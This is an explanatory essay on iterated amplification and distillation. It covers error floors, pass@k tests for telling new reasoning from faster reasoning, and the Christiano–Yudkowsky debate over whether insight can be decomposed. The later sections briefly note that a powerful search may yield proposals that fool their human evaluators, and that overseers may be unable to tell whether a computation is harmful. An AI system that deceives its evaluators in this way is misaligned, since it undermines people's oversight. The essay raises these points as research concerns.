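# Diminishing returns in iterated self-improvement

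## How amplification and distillation form a loop

Iterated self-improvement is a way of training an AI system on its own best work. Developers let a trained model put far more effort into each question than it normally would, collect the better answers, train the model to give those answers straight away, and then repeat the process with the improved model. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. At about the same time, AI safety researchers proposed much the same procedure for tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use several versions of it. Because each improved model can produce better answers for the next round of training, the process could in principle lead to very large improvements. Researchers disagree about whether it does. The gains may stop at some level, or they may keep shrinking without ever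 quite stopping. It is also often hard to tell whether a later model reasons in ways that the first one could not, or reaches the same answers faster.

When a client asks a tax adviser a question she cannot answer on the spot, she may spend a day reading the rules and trying two or three approaches on paper, then come back with a good answer. This is amplification, in which the same person gives a better answer by putting more work into it. A model can be amplified by giving it more time, running more copies together, searching through possibilities, or splitting the question into parts. After enough similar cases, the adviser recognises the question and can answer at once. This is distillation, which for a model means training it to give directly, and with less computation, the answers that the amplified system gave slowly. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round.

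The rounds form a loop because the adviser's next day of thought starts from a better place. Answers that used to cost her a day are now free, so a day takes her into questions that would once have needed a week. In symbols:

model(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(model(n)))

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the loop compactly. Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and the method is to train M to imitate Amp(M), over and over. The starting point, model(0), is the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the rounds under study began. A Go program may start from random play, but a language model has usually already been trained on a large part of the internet.

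### Four forms of the loop

In games, amplification is search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain of stones. The network picks moves quickly, while a tree search picks better ones slowly by simulating 10,000 continuations from the position. They trained the network to imitate the search, then used it to steer the next search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Steering halved the speed of the search, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original, so learning from the first search improved play much more than searching for longer did.

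Most questions, unlike games, have no fixed rules for scoring an answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train models on such questions, for example comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person splits the question into smaller ones about cost, riders and risks, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to answer the whole question directly. The copies need not work together efficiently, because the model still has something to learn if ten of them do 10% better than one. The experiments covered only five artificial problems, such as applying a reshuffling of 64 items dozens of times, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, and needed tens of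 thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved cases. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people can break up messy real questions in this way.

A third form needs no person. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, had a language model write many answers to each problem, score them itself, keep the best one and train on it. This works only if the model is better at picking a good answer than at producing one on the first try. That advantage is usually called the generation–verification gap, defined as how much a model's outputs improve when it selects among them by its own judgement. With this method Phi-4-mini, a small model, went from 30% to 45% on a set of competition mathematics problems and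 from 73% to 89% on school word problems. The model had trained on these same problems, so the scores probably overstate the gains somewhat, although it never saw the correct answers.

The remaining form is reinforcement learning on self-generated solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic test marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This combines amplification (finding a solution through many attempts) with distillation (learning to produce it on the first attempt), though people who work on it seldom use either word. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar method, in which reasoning models generate proofs and programs until some turn out well, and those are added to the training data for the next base model.

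These forms differ greatly in how they judge whether one answer is better than another. In Hex, answers are judged by the rules of the game. These rules are an outside check, which is a test that does not depend on the model's own judgement. Proof checkers and experiments are other examples. Sun and colleagues' basic method has no outside check. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between their method and Anthony's is that theirs lacks an external objective. OpenAI, where they did the work, similarly said that the game-playing method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while theirs has to build one up.

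A process called "self-improvement" may or may not include a check. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it as an automated, repeated process and expressly allow verifiers from outside the model. Outside help is not always a check, however. When Sun and colleagues mixed in answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scores on competition mathematics rose by one to three points, but on the school problems one small model gained nothing and the other lost almost a point. DeepSeek-V3 itself got about 40% of the competition problems wrong. Its answers were a second opinion, which helps only to the extent that it is better than the small model's own answer.

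### A worked example: the floor at 4%

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an essay critical of Christiano's scheme, mentions in passing that distillation may introduce small amounts of noise and error. Small errors matter more in a loop than in a single training run. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, and in each round amplification halves the error rate, then distillation adds 2 percentage points because the copy is imperfect.

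| Round | Error at the start | After amplification | After distillation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 22% | 18 points |
| 2 | 22% | 11% | 13% | 9 points |
| 3 | 13% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 8.5% | 4.25% | 6.25% | 2.25 points |

The error settles at 4%, where amplification halves it to 2% and distillation adds the 2 points back. In general, if amplification multiplies the error by a and distillation adds d points, the error settles at d / (1 − a), which here is 2 / (1 − ½) = 4.

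Better copying lowers that floor. If distillation adds 1 point, the error settles at 2%. Stronger amplification also lowers it, to about 2.7% if each round of amplification cuts the error to a quarter. One way to achieve that is to amplify twice before each distillation, so that the copying loss is added less often. Other improvements only get the error to the same floor sooner. A base model that starts at 22% saves exactly one round, and chips that run every round in half the time halve the wait. Running more rounds doesn't lower the 4% floor either. A model that started at 2% would get worse, going to 3%, then 3.5%, and on up towards 4%. AlphaGo Zero's developers guarded against that kind of decline by replacing the current player only when the new one beat it.

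Anthony and colleagues' description of their Hex program fits this arithmetic. The gap between the network and the improved search limits how much better the next network can be, and the quality of the imitation determines how close it gets to that limit.

Sun and colleagues found a similar curve in language models. They measured how improbable a model's answers were according to its own probabilities, a rough stand-in for quality. Over ten passes of training, this measure fell quickly at first and then flattened. The Phi-4-mini data fitted an exponential curve well, meaning that each step closed a fixed share of the remaining distance, as it does for the error in the table. But ten points that flatten would also fit a curve that keeps falling slowly without ever levelling off, so this is good evidence that improvement slows and weaker evidence that it has a limit. In the table, amplification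 halves the error at every step, so the starting point has no effect on the floor, but in Sun and colleagues' equations the generation–verification gap shrinks during training, and a model that starts with a wider gap ends up better.

### How the rounds run out

The loop can stop if the gap shrinks until amplification no longer improves on the model's immediate answers. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the Go program as converging on a fixed point of its search, where the player is so well trained that searching no longer changes its choice of move. That point could be perfect play, or it could just be where a weak search stops helping. Forethought noted in early 2025 that many techniques for using more computation on a question reached a plateau, beyond which adding computation would not help, but also that laboratories were finding better techniques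 very quickly.

Errors can also build up while amplification still works, as happens at 4% in the example. This looks the same as amplification no longer helping, because in both cases the new model is no better than the old one. Comparing the model with its own amplified version shows which has happened. If they score the same, amplification no longer helps, but if the amplified version is still clearly better, distillation is losing the gain.

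Christiano and colleagues observed the copying loss directly. Their model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the model was on questions one level shallower, because a deeper question needs several correct sub-answers. If ten sub-answers are each 98% reliable and their mistakes are independent, all ten are correct only 82% of the time. Without an outside check, the wrong answers go into the training data along with the right ones, and the next model learns both as correct.

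Or the rounds may keep working but become too expensive. If every round in the table uses the same amount of computation, a point of improvement takes eight times as much computation in round four as in round one. If each round instead needs twice the computation of the one before, it takes 64 times as much. The method has not failed at that stage, and someone with a larger budget could continue.

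### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A ceiling is a level that no number of further rounds will pass. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort brings a smaller gain, which can happen with or without a ceiling. A loop whose rounds add 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to some measure of ability never gets past 2. A loop whose rounds add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually passes any level, but it needs 83 rounds to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. The two loops are identical for the first two rounds, and a little measurement noise could still hide the difference after five or six.

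The choice of scale alone can make gains appear to shrink or hold steady. Percentage scores have a ceiling because no model can get more than 100% of a test right. With perfect copying, the error rate in the worked example would fall from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The gain in percentage points would halve each round, but progress measured as a ratio would not slow, because the model would still halve its mistakes every time.

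### The training loop and the research loop

Everything described so far belongs to the training loop, in which a system repeatedly learns from its own amplified outputs. AI systems also write code, run experiments and suggest changes to training methods. This work is part of a wider cycle, the research loop, in which AI systems help people design the next AI system or replace them in doing so. The two loops are not clearly separated in the field's vocabulary. Yang and colleagues, for example, use "self-improvement" for both models that learn from their own data and models that run their own development process.

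The training loop runs with a fixed strength of amplification and a fixed copying loss, but the research loop can change both. If a person or a program finds a way to distill that loses 1 point instead of 2, the floor drops from 4% to 2%. A plateau in one training run is therefore evidence about that recipe, and showing that the next recipe will plateau at the same level takes further argument. Likewise, a training loop that improved without limit would not show that research could too, because research would still have to wait for chips and for long experiments to finish.

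*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), measures the research loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a laboratory makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more computing power, which the scenario counts separately. In one extreme example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a particular model every year and would reach hard limits after five to ten years. A hundredfold multiplier would bring a halving every 3.65 days, and the same limits after 18 to 37 days. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, but they show that a very fast research loop can still reach a fixed limit. A laboratory may also speed up because it bought more chips or because its engineers get through routine code faster, and neither requires a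 model to reason in a new way.

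## How to tell new reasoning from faster reasoning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is, in Bostrom's definition, "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). The tax adviser, for example, could work ten times faster, bring in nine colleagues, or find something in the tax code that neither she nor her colleagues would have found however long they worked.

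*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, even if it is no better or faster at the tasks they can do. This is more usable than defining quality as being "qualitatively smarter", which gives a researcher nothing to measure. Evidence of speed would then be the same set of solved problems in less time. Evidence of collective ability would be gains that come from adding copies, mostly on tasks that split into parts. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Evidence of quality would be a solution to a problem that the old mind still cannot solve with all the extra time and copies.

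Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, drew a similar distinction two decades earlier. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. A training round does rewire the model, so the sped-up dog is not quite the right comparison. The test for a training loop is whether the rewiring does anything that a faster clock would not have done.

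### The equal-resources test

To check whether training has improved a model's reasoning or only its speed, evaluators can give the old model the time or computation that the new one saves, as longer runs or more attempts. If the old model can then solve every problem the new one solves, training has only made the model faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could feel an intelligence explosion if everything in it sped up uniformly. A speedup is noticeable only by comparison with something that has not sped up. The test compensates for the difference in speed between the two models, so any advantage the new one still has must come from something else.

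The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They gave Codex 164 short programming problems and checked the output of its programs with small automatic tests called unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. A later model that solved 70% on its first attempt might therefore solve only problems that Codex could already solve in 100 attempts.

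If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct attempt. With one success in 200 attempts, half of the groups of 100 contain it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%.

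Chen and colleagues warn that putting c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5%, which makes the true pass@100 39%. Over many repetitions of a 200-attempt experiment, the simpler formula averages about 33%, while the estimator above averages 39%. The error is largest when successes are rare, as they typically are for the old model on hard problems. The simpler formula therefore makes the old model look weaker than it is and the new one look more original.

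One of the Codex problems had a success rate of about 0.5%. The model was given a program that scrambles text by rotating each group of three letters, and had to write the program that unscrambles it. At that rate, at least one of 256 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.995^256, or about 72%. Suppose training produces a model that solves the problem on 60% of first attempts. The old model has the same chance of solving it within 183 attempts, so training may have added only speed, not a new skill. Problem A in the table is this one, and problem B is an invented one that the old model solves once in ten million attempts and the new model solves once in five.

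| Attempts | A, old model | A, new model | B, old model | B, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.00001% | 20% |
| 16 | 8% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% | 97% |
| 256 | 72% | over 99.9% | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

With enough attempts, the old model catches up with the new one on problem A, but on problem B it does not catch up within any number of attempts a researcher is likely to pay for. A real experiment would be less conclusive, because the researcher would not know the old model's success rate on B. If she saw it fail 1,024 times, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Anyone who claims that only the new model can solve a problem should therefore report how many attempts the old model had. They should also compare the models problem by problem, since two models can each solve 70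 problems out of 100 without solving the same 70.

### Where the test can go wrong

A model can get the right answer without reasoning correctly. In the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI researchers often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Guessing helps the old model more, because the new one already solves many of these problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for models before and after reinforcement learning, and acknowledges the problem for mathematics. It treats the measure as more reliable for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

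No solution is strictly impossible for a language model, because the model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With enough attempts it would eventually write any solution, and so, as Yue and colleagues point out, would a program that picked words at random. Calling a problem impossible for an older model can therefore only mean that solving it was too expensive, and that depends on the price of computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better chips and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, and a budget that now buys 1,000 attempts would buy 65 million. The old model could then solve, more slowly, some problems that only the new model can solve on today's budget, even though neither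 model had changed.

pass@k also assumes that somebody can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct programs. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When the unit tests chose among 100 attempts, the figure rose to 77.5%, but when the researchers took the attempt to which the model itself gave the highest average probability, it was only 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on an outside check. Where no such check exists, an old model that is right once in 200 attempts leaves its user with 200 candidates and no good way to choose, while a new model that is right 60% of the time is useful straight away. It would be odd to tell that user that training had bought only speed.

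Separate attempts may also be a poor use of the old model's extra computation. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the old model gets each step right half the time. If it starts afresh on every attempt, it completes the proof about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If a proof checker tests each step, the model can retry that step until it is right, and it needs only about 80 single-step tries in total. Failure at large k is therefore evidence only about independent attempts, and a researcher should try better forms of amplification before claiming that the old model could not have found the proof.

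Smaller choices, such as the randomness setting and the length of each attempt, can also bias the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized model did best at a randomness setting of 0.2 when it had one attempt and 0.8 when it had 100, because more varied attempts cover more possibilities. Using a single setting for every number of attempts, or for both models, can therefore put one model at a disadvantage. If the new model writes ten times as much per attempt, it uses more resources even when both models get the same number of attempts.

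Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, misleads in both directions. If the base model saw a solution before the rounds began, it may produce the memorised answer somewhere among many attempts, and the new model will seem only faster even if it now works the problem out. If the solution entered during later training, the new model will seem to have learned to solve a new problem when it has only memorised the answer. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had learned from GitHub, where more than ten public collections already held solutions to problems from one popular programming contest site. Even so, they did not regard handwriting as a guarantee that the problems were new.

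### Evidence beyond the final answer

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer makes lucky guesses much less of a problem, though it doesn't eliminate them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written chain of thought are correct. Reading that many solutions by hand is impractical, so Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge and checked its reliability on a smaller number themselves. The judge's mistakes add up as the number of attempts, k, grows. If the old model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 100 times, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of such cases, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one.

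Another approach is to measure how probable the new model's solution is under the old model. Any long text is improbable as a whole because it could be worded in so many ways, so researchers use an average over the text called perplexity. A perplexity of 1.25 means that the old model gave each successive word, or piece of a word, a probability of 0.8 on average (strictly, the geometric mean). If the new solutions have about the same perplexity under the old model as its own solutions do, they probably contain little that the old model couldn't have produced. Yue and colleagues used this test alongside pass@k.

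Perplexity is an average over all the words in a solution, so it can hide the one step that matters. Suppose the old model easily predicts a 1,000-word solution except for one word, the name of the theorem that solves the problem, which it gave a probability of one in a million. That word raises the perplexity from 1.25 to only about 1.27. A change of layout or vocabulary can raise it much more without any new idea. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting an unfamiliar style than an unfamiliar idea. It would be more informative to find the few places where the old model gave the text the lowest probability and examine the reasoning there.

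Transfer to unlike problems mainly helps rule out memorisation. If training on algebra also improves a model's work on scheduling puzzles, the model has learned something more general than a stock of algebra solutions. But it may have learned only to do something more often, such as checking each line before going on, which the old model may already have done in one attempt out of fifty. Transfer alone is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning, and researchers need to repeat the equal-resources test on the scheduling puzzles.

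Another test is whether experts can learn from the model's solutions, as when researchers taught chess grandmasters ideas drawn from the game program AlphaZero. If experts improve after studying the solutions, the solutions contain something new to them, although the base model might still have produced the same idea once in a thousand attempts. A negative result is ambiguous, because experts could fail to learn from a solution that has nothing to teach or from one that is too far from anything they know. On the second possibility, Hutter observes that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, and suggests that a society of growing intelligence might come to look like noise from outside.

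### Boden's three kinds of creativity

These tests treat novelty as one thing, but the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided it into three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, for example by applying a method from one field to another. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of an established style or theory, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded. Geometers did this in the nineteenth century when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

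The equal-resources test suits exploratory creativity best, because the space is fixed and the only question is how far each model gets in it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could find moves that astonished professionals without changing the rules of Go. Combinations are easy to produce in large numbers, but the few good ones are hard to recognise, so an old model with a strong outside check may do nearly as well as a new one. A transformation of the space would be the most convincing sign of quality in Bostrom's sense.

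A change of rules is the hardest kind of creativity to establish for a language model, since nobody can write down the rules of the space in which it works. The model's training data includes the geometers and many others who made progress by dropping an assumption, so this is already one of its familiar moves. Any change of rules can also count as a step in a larger space, where the steps are changes of rules. Boden's scheme can therefore describe how much of a field a result rearranges, but it cannot determine whether the old model would have reached that result with more attempts.

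Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Comparing a model with its base model tests for the first kind. A model could learn to derive a 200-year-old theorem that it could not derive before. It could also produce a result new to mathematics that the base model would have reached in 300 attempts.

### If the difference is one of degree

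The difference between new reasoning and faster reasoning is probably one of degree. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computer program by hand, so in principle she can do whatever the most capable AI system does, very slowly. One could argue that better reasoning is therefore just much faster reasoning with a better memory. But she needs the program first. Having paper and time doesn't mean she knows how to play chess like a champion, and finding the method may be the hard part, so a fair test should give the old system more time and more attempts but not the method. Even then the line isn't sharp, because a long enough search through possible programs would also find the method.

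Researchers can report how much more computation the old model needs to match the new one, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer about whether the reasoning is new. Genewein and colleagues treat progress in algorithms in a similar way, as equivalent to having more chips. They estimate that each year better algorithms are worth about three times as much computation, cheaper hardware 1.5 times and larger budgets 2.5 times, or roughly tenfold together. The method works only for levels of performance that the older algorithms can reach with enough computation. Genewein and colleagues also think that growth in computation could unlock abilities that no current model or group of AI agents can reach, even on very large budgets.

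Comparing how many attempts the old and new models need is more revealing across a range of difficulties than on any one problem. If training raises the accuracy of the model that gets half its steps right to 98% per step, then on a 10-step problem with no checks along the way, the old model needs about 840 times as many attempts as the new one. On a 20-step problem it needs about 700,000 times as many, and on a 40-step problem about 490 billion. The new model has no new ideas and only makes fewer mistakes, yet no fixed multiple of attempts would let the old model keep up as problems get longer. If the ratio had stayed near 840 at every length, enough extra attempts could have fully replaced the training, and "faster" would be a fair description. With a checker at every step, the ratio stays constant at about two. So how much training extends the range of problems a model can solve depends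 partly on which checks the old model could have used.

Speed may also turn into quality over time. Bostrom held that a superintelligence of any of his three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. *Superintelligence 5* describes the forms as differing in direct reach but having the same indirect reach. Wilks (2019) called this an odd conclusion. His doubt seems right for Vinge's dog, which would not design a better brain no matter how many years it had. It is less clearly right for a model in a training loop, where the time saved in one round is used for harder problems in the next. Finding that one round brought only speed therefore does not rule out better reasoning after twenty rounds.

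## The view that small steps add up to any result

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification and distillation as a way to build capable AI systems that stay under human control, is the most hopeful about how far repeated rounds of this process can go. He thinks hard thinking consists largely of easier thinking. If so, a system that can handle the easy parts and combine the results can work up to questions far beyond those it could answer at first.

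Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, imagines a system that cannot answer the question "Does salt or sugar dissolve better in water?" A person asks it smaller questions, such as how to measure solubility and how much of each will dissolve in a litre of water. The system can answer these (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar), and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. In the general version, the person has a day to answer and the system takes a second per question, so the person could ask more than 80,000 questions even without running copies of the system in parallel.

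Christiano calls a system reachable if a chain of rounds leads to it and each system in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every system would be reachable from one that does nothing. This could be possible because a person takes part in every amplification and contributes her own abilities. The opposite of reachability is an obstruction, a line between weaker and stronger systems that no amplification of a weaker one can cross, so extra rounds do not get past it.

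This view depends on how good the person is to begin with. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists among the scheme's key assumptions that at least some human experts can apply amplification repeatedly to reach arbitrarily high ability at the task. Similarly, a computer with a few basic instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time, and further instructions only make it faster. But if it lacks one of the essential instructions, extra memory won't help. Christiano is betting that human reasoning already has the equivalent of all the essential instructions.

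### One level per round

The idealised form of the scheme is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a day to answer a question. She may put smaller questions to copies of the same arrangement, each consisting of a person with a day and copies of her own to consult. This makes a tree of people with no bottom level.

Each round of training is meant to add one level to a finite version of this tree. If model(0) gives no useful answers, the first amplification is a person working alone, and model(1) learns to imitate her. In the second round she consults copies of model(1), which is like a person consulting other people, and model(2) learns to imitate that combination. After n rounds, the model imitates a tree n levels deep.

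Without distillation, the tree soon needs too many people to be practical. If each person asks ten questions, a tree of six levels contains 111,111 people. With distillation, one person in the sixth round works with ten copies of model(5), each of which replaces 11,111 people. Producing an answer takes roughly the same amount of work each round, while the tree being replaced grows about tenfold.

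The match between rounds and levels assumes perfect copying, which the example with the 4% error floor lacked. It also depends on how amplification works. If the person may ask only one question of one assistant, the rounds build a chain. If amplification means giving the same worker twice as long to think, ten rounds turn one day into 1,024 days and there is no tree. In one of Christiano's designs, the assistants may create further assistants, so a single round can go many levels deep. In another, all the workers share a large memory and can run programs on it, so the number of levels no longer measures much.

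Christiano also argues that, under fairly simple assumptions, the rounds converge on a fixed point very similar to HCH. Improvement therefore stops even on the most hopeful view, though he claims it stops very late, after the system can do whatever careful reasoning can do. Even then, the system could not learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run by reasoning alone.

### The objection that insight does not divide

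In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI safety, doubts that the fixed point is so high. He describes a neural network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, but only up to a limit. One could train a second network to go directly to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it further from there, and repeat the process. The result would reach the limit sooner but would not pass it, because the procedure never checks whether the network's moves are winning, whereas AlphaGo's rounds used the rules of Go to check this.

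In a reply printed with the essay, Christiano accepts the comparison and agrees that amplification cannot do better than letting the person think for as long as she likes. He does not see this as a serious limit, because he expects people, even those with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter. Much of the dispute is about whether he is right when the thinking is split into short pieces.

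In 2016, Christiano himself had raised the case of a group that must write a very good textbook on general relativity, although each member works for only one day and has never learned calculus. Perhaps nobody can learn the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. He called this a hard problem. In Yudkowsky's version, the workers start the day knowing arithmetic and know algebra by the evening. He asks how they would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He picked it because no everyday metaphor conveys it to someone who doesn't know calculus.

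Yudkowsky allows that the workers could do it by acting as clerks who carry out a program they don't understand. Enough clerks can run any program, but someone has to write it, and for an unsolved problem that may be most of the work. Yudkowsky's larger worry is safety, because clerks who can't follow the whole computation can't tell whether it is harmful, however good their intentions. Christiano replies that he does not expect a system to be safe merely because its parts are. He hopes to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing harmful aims and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such aims.

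The discussion under the essay considered how short the pieces could be. A commenter argued that working out how to upload a human mind to a computer would take the equivalent of at least a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, however it was split up. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each, about 1,900 years of work in total, really could not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace one scientist with a week, except as clerks.

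Another commenter pointed to the time each newcomer needs to catch up. A scientist might spend her whole week reading her predecessors' work. If this is right, progress has a real limit. When the record is short, catching up takes two days and leaves five for new work. Once it takes all seven, progress stops, no matter how many scientists follow.

Christiano answers that no one needs to read the whole record. The group can divide up the knowledge as well as the work, with each person responsible for one condition that a theory must satisfy. He claims that people can divide up anything they can formalise, including calculus, because intuition is only a faster way to reach what the formal steps would reach anyway. This seems convincing for knowledge that has already been formalised, but less so for invention, which often comes before formalisation. Mathematicians used calculus productively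 for well over a century before they gave it rigorous foundations, so a group in 1680 that could pass on only formal statements might have had little to pass on.

#### Skills that take years to form

People learn some skills through long practice and cannot explain them. An experienced translator can tell that a phrase is wrong without knowing why. If she sees the text one word at a time, she may never use that knowledge. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on AI alignment, with the sharpest form of this argument. If a person can use a skill only on the kind of input she learned it on, a scheme that never shows her such input loses the skill.

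Christiano's model of such an obstruction uses a brain that holds a random yes-or-no answer for every possible string of ones and zeros. The only way to get an answer is to read the string aloud to the brain's owner, one digit per second. A worker who has one day can hear at most 86,400 digits. No number of these workers can find the answer for a string of 86,401 digits, because the answers are random and those for shorter strings give no hint about it.

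Real skills are less extreme, since there are usually reasons why a translation sounds right. Christiano accepts that amplification would lose the translator's intuition and would have to rebuild the skill, with access to whatever data it needs. For him the question is whether people without the training could still learn to translate as well, given enough time. Perhaps they could, with grammars, dictionaries and a large collection of texts, but it may take them a long time. Language models learned to translate from examples without first mastering linguistics, and explicit linguistics might be harder for a system to learn than translation itself. Christiano took Dai's criticism seriously. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a competition for objections to his approach, he awarded Dai $5,000 for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility, roughly the disposition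 to accept correction, in small pieces.

#### Ideas that come rarely

When a problem seems to need a stroke of insight, Christiano proposes searching through many people's ideas instead. If one researcher in 1,000 would hit on the right idea in a week, a group of 20 has only a 2% chance of finding it in that time, but a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance and a group of 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. The group needs to find the idea only once, because it can then go into the training data and the next model will have it from the start. However, knowing one good idea does not necessarily make a model better at having others.

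This works only if someone recognises the idea when it appears. Suppose a discovery takes three ideas, each with that same chance of one in 1,000. The group needs about 3,000 tries on average if it can confirm each idea as it arrives, but about a billion if nothing looks promising until all three are in place. Christiano also warns that a powerful search may find a proposal that fools the people evaluating it. For some ideas, the chance per researcher may be far below one in 1,000. For example, people who don't know calculus are unlikely to propose general relativity in as many weeks as a laboratory could fund.

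Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the exchange in his newsletter. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks cannot easily be broken up, but was optimistic that experiments would settle the question. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and if so, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years.

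### Early tests

Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and thought they had not. Christiano replied that progress on some easier questions, including physics problems, was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. It is fair to distinguish slow experiments from failed ones, but his forecast had been about results.

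The five artificial problems that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used in 2018 all had known decompositions. For example, to find where an item ends up after 64 identical reshuffles, one can find where it is after 32, then where another 32 would take it. Halving the number six times leaves a single reshuffle, which the model can look up. The model's success is good evidence that a model can use this kind of decomposition once it has one, but not that a person or machine can find one for an unsolved problem.

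Ought, a non-profit laboratory, studied whether people can do complex thinking together when each of them sees only a small part of it, an idea it called factored cognition. In a 2020 experiment, its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The participants exposed some false claims, because an argument for a false claim often had an implausible step. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. People might agree more about steps in a proof, since film reviews are vague, but most questions that people care about are more like film reviews than like reshuffles.

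### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that had to write out the whole solution managed five or six disks, at most 63 moves, and almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

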